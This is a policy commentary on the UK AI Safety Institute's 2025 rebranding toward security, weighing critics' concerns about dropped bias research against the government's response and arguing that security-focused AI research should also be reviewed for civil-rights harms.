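Critics of the UK institute's renaming in February 2025 feared that a focus on security would displace research on discrimination and other social harms. In *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic to help transform* (Meyer, 2025), Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, said that the government seemed to be signalling that bias was no longer a priority, and that it was unclear whether there was still a plan to deal with the harms the institute would stop studying. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* also quoted experts who saw a move from safety towards national security. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change "disappointing", according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025).

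Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, replied in his statement that the new name better reflected the priorities the institute's staff "have always focussed on". He said his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on AI assurance, which is meant to ensure organisations adopt AI responsibly. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle also said the change matched what the public expected of such an institute.

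The word "always" is hard to defend. The Independent reported that when Rishi Sunak announced the institute in 2023, he said it would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" up to the most extreme. Meyer notes that the institute had also invited grant applications on social harms. So the government had narrowed the institute's task, regardless of what its staff mostly worked on.

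But the critics were only partly right. Meyer wrote that the institute no longer appeared to be studying social risks or the loss of control over AI. Its research agenda, published that May, included autonomous systems, societal resilience and the manipulation of people by AI. Bias was the main subject to disappear. Kyle didn't give the Fairness Innovation Challenge's budget in his statement or his letter, so it is unclear from them whether research on bias shrank or only moved.

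The case is also weak evidence about research on protecting AI systems, because the government changed the name mainly to emphasise crime and national security. Musser and colleagues recommend that researchers who study attacks on AI consult those who study bias. Both groups have to find out where a dataset came from and how its contents changed the model's behaviour.

Some security research can harm people's rights even when it succeeds. If the police use face recognition at a protest, a more secure system would also recognise people who wear sunglasses to avoid identification, and protesters would lose one of their few ways to stay anonymous. Musser and colleagues advise organisations to ask whether a high-risk AI system harms underrepresented groups, as well as how to protect it. A review panel of only engineers might not ask this, so funders should include someone who studies civil rights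 on panels for such projects.
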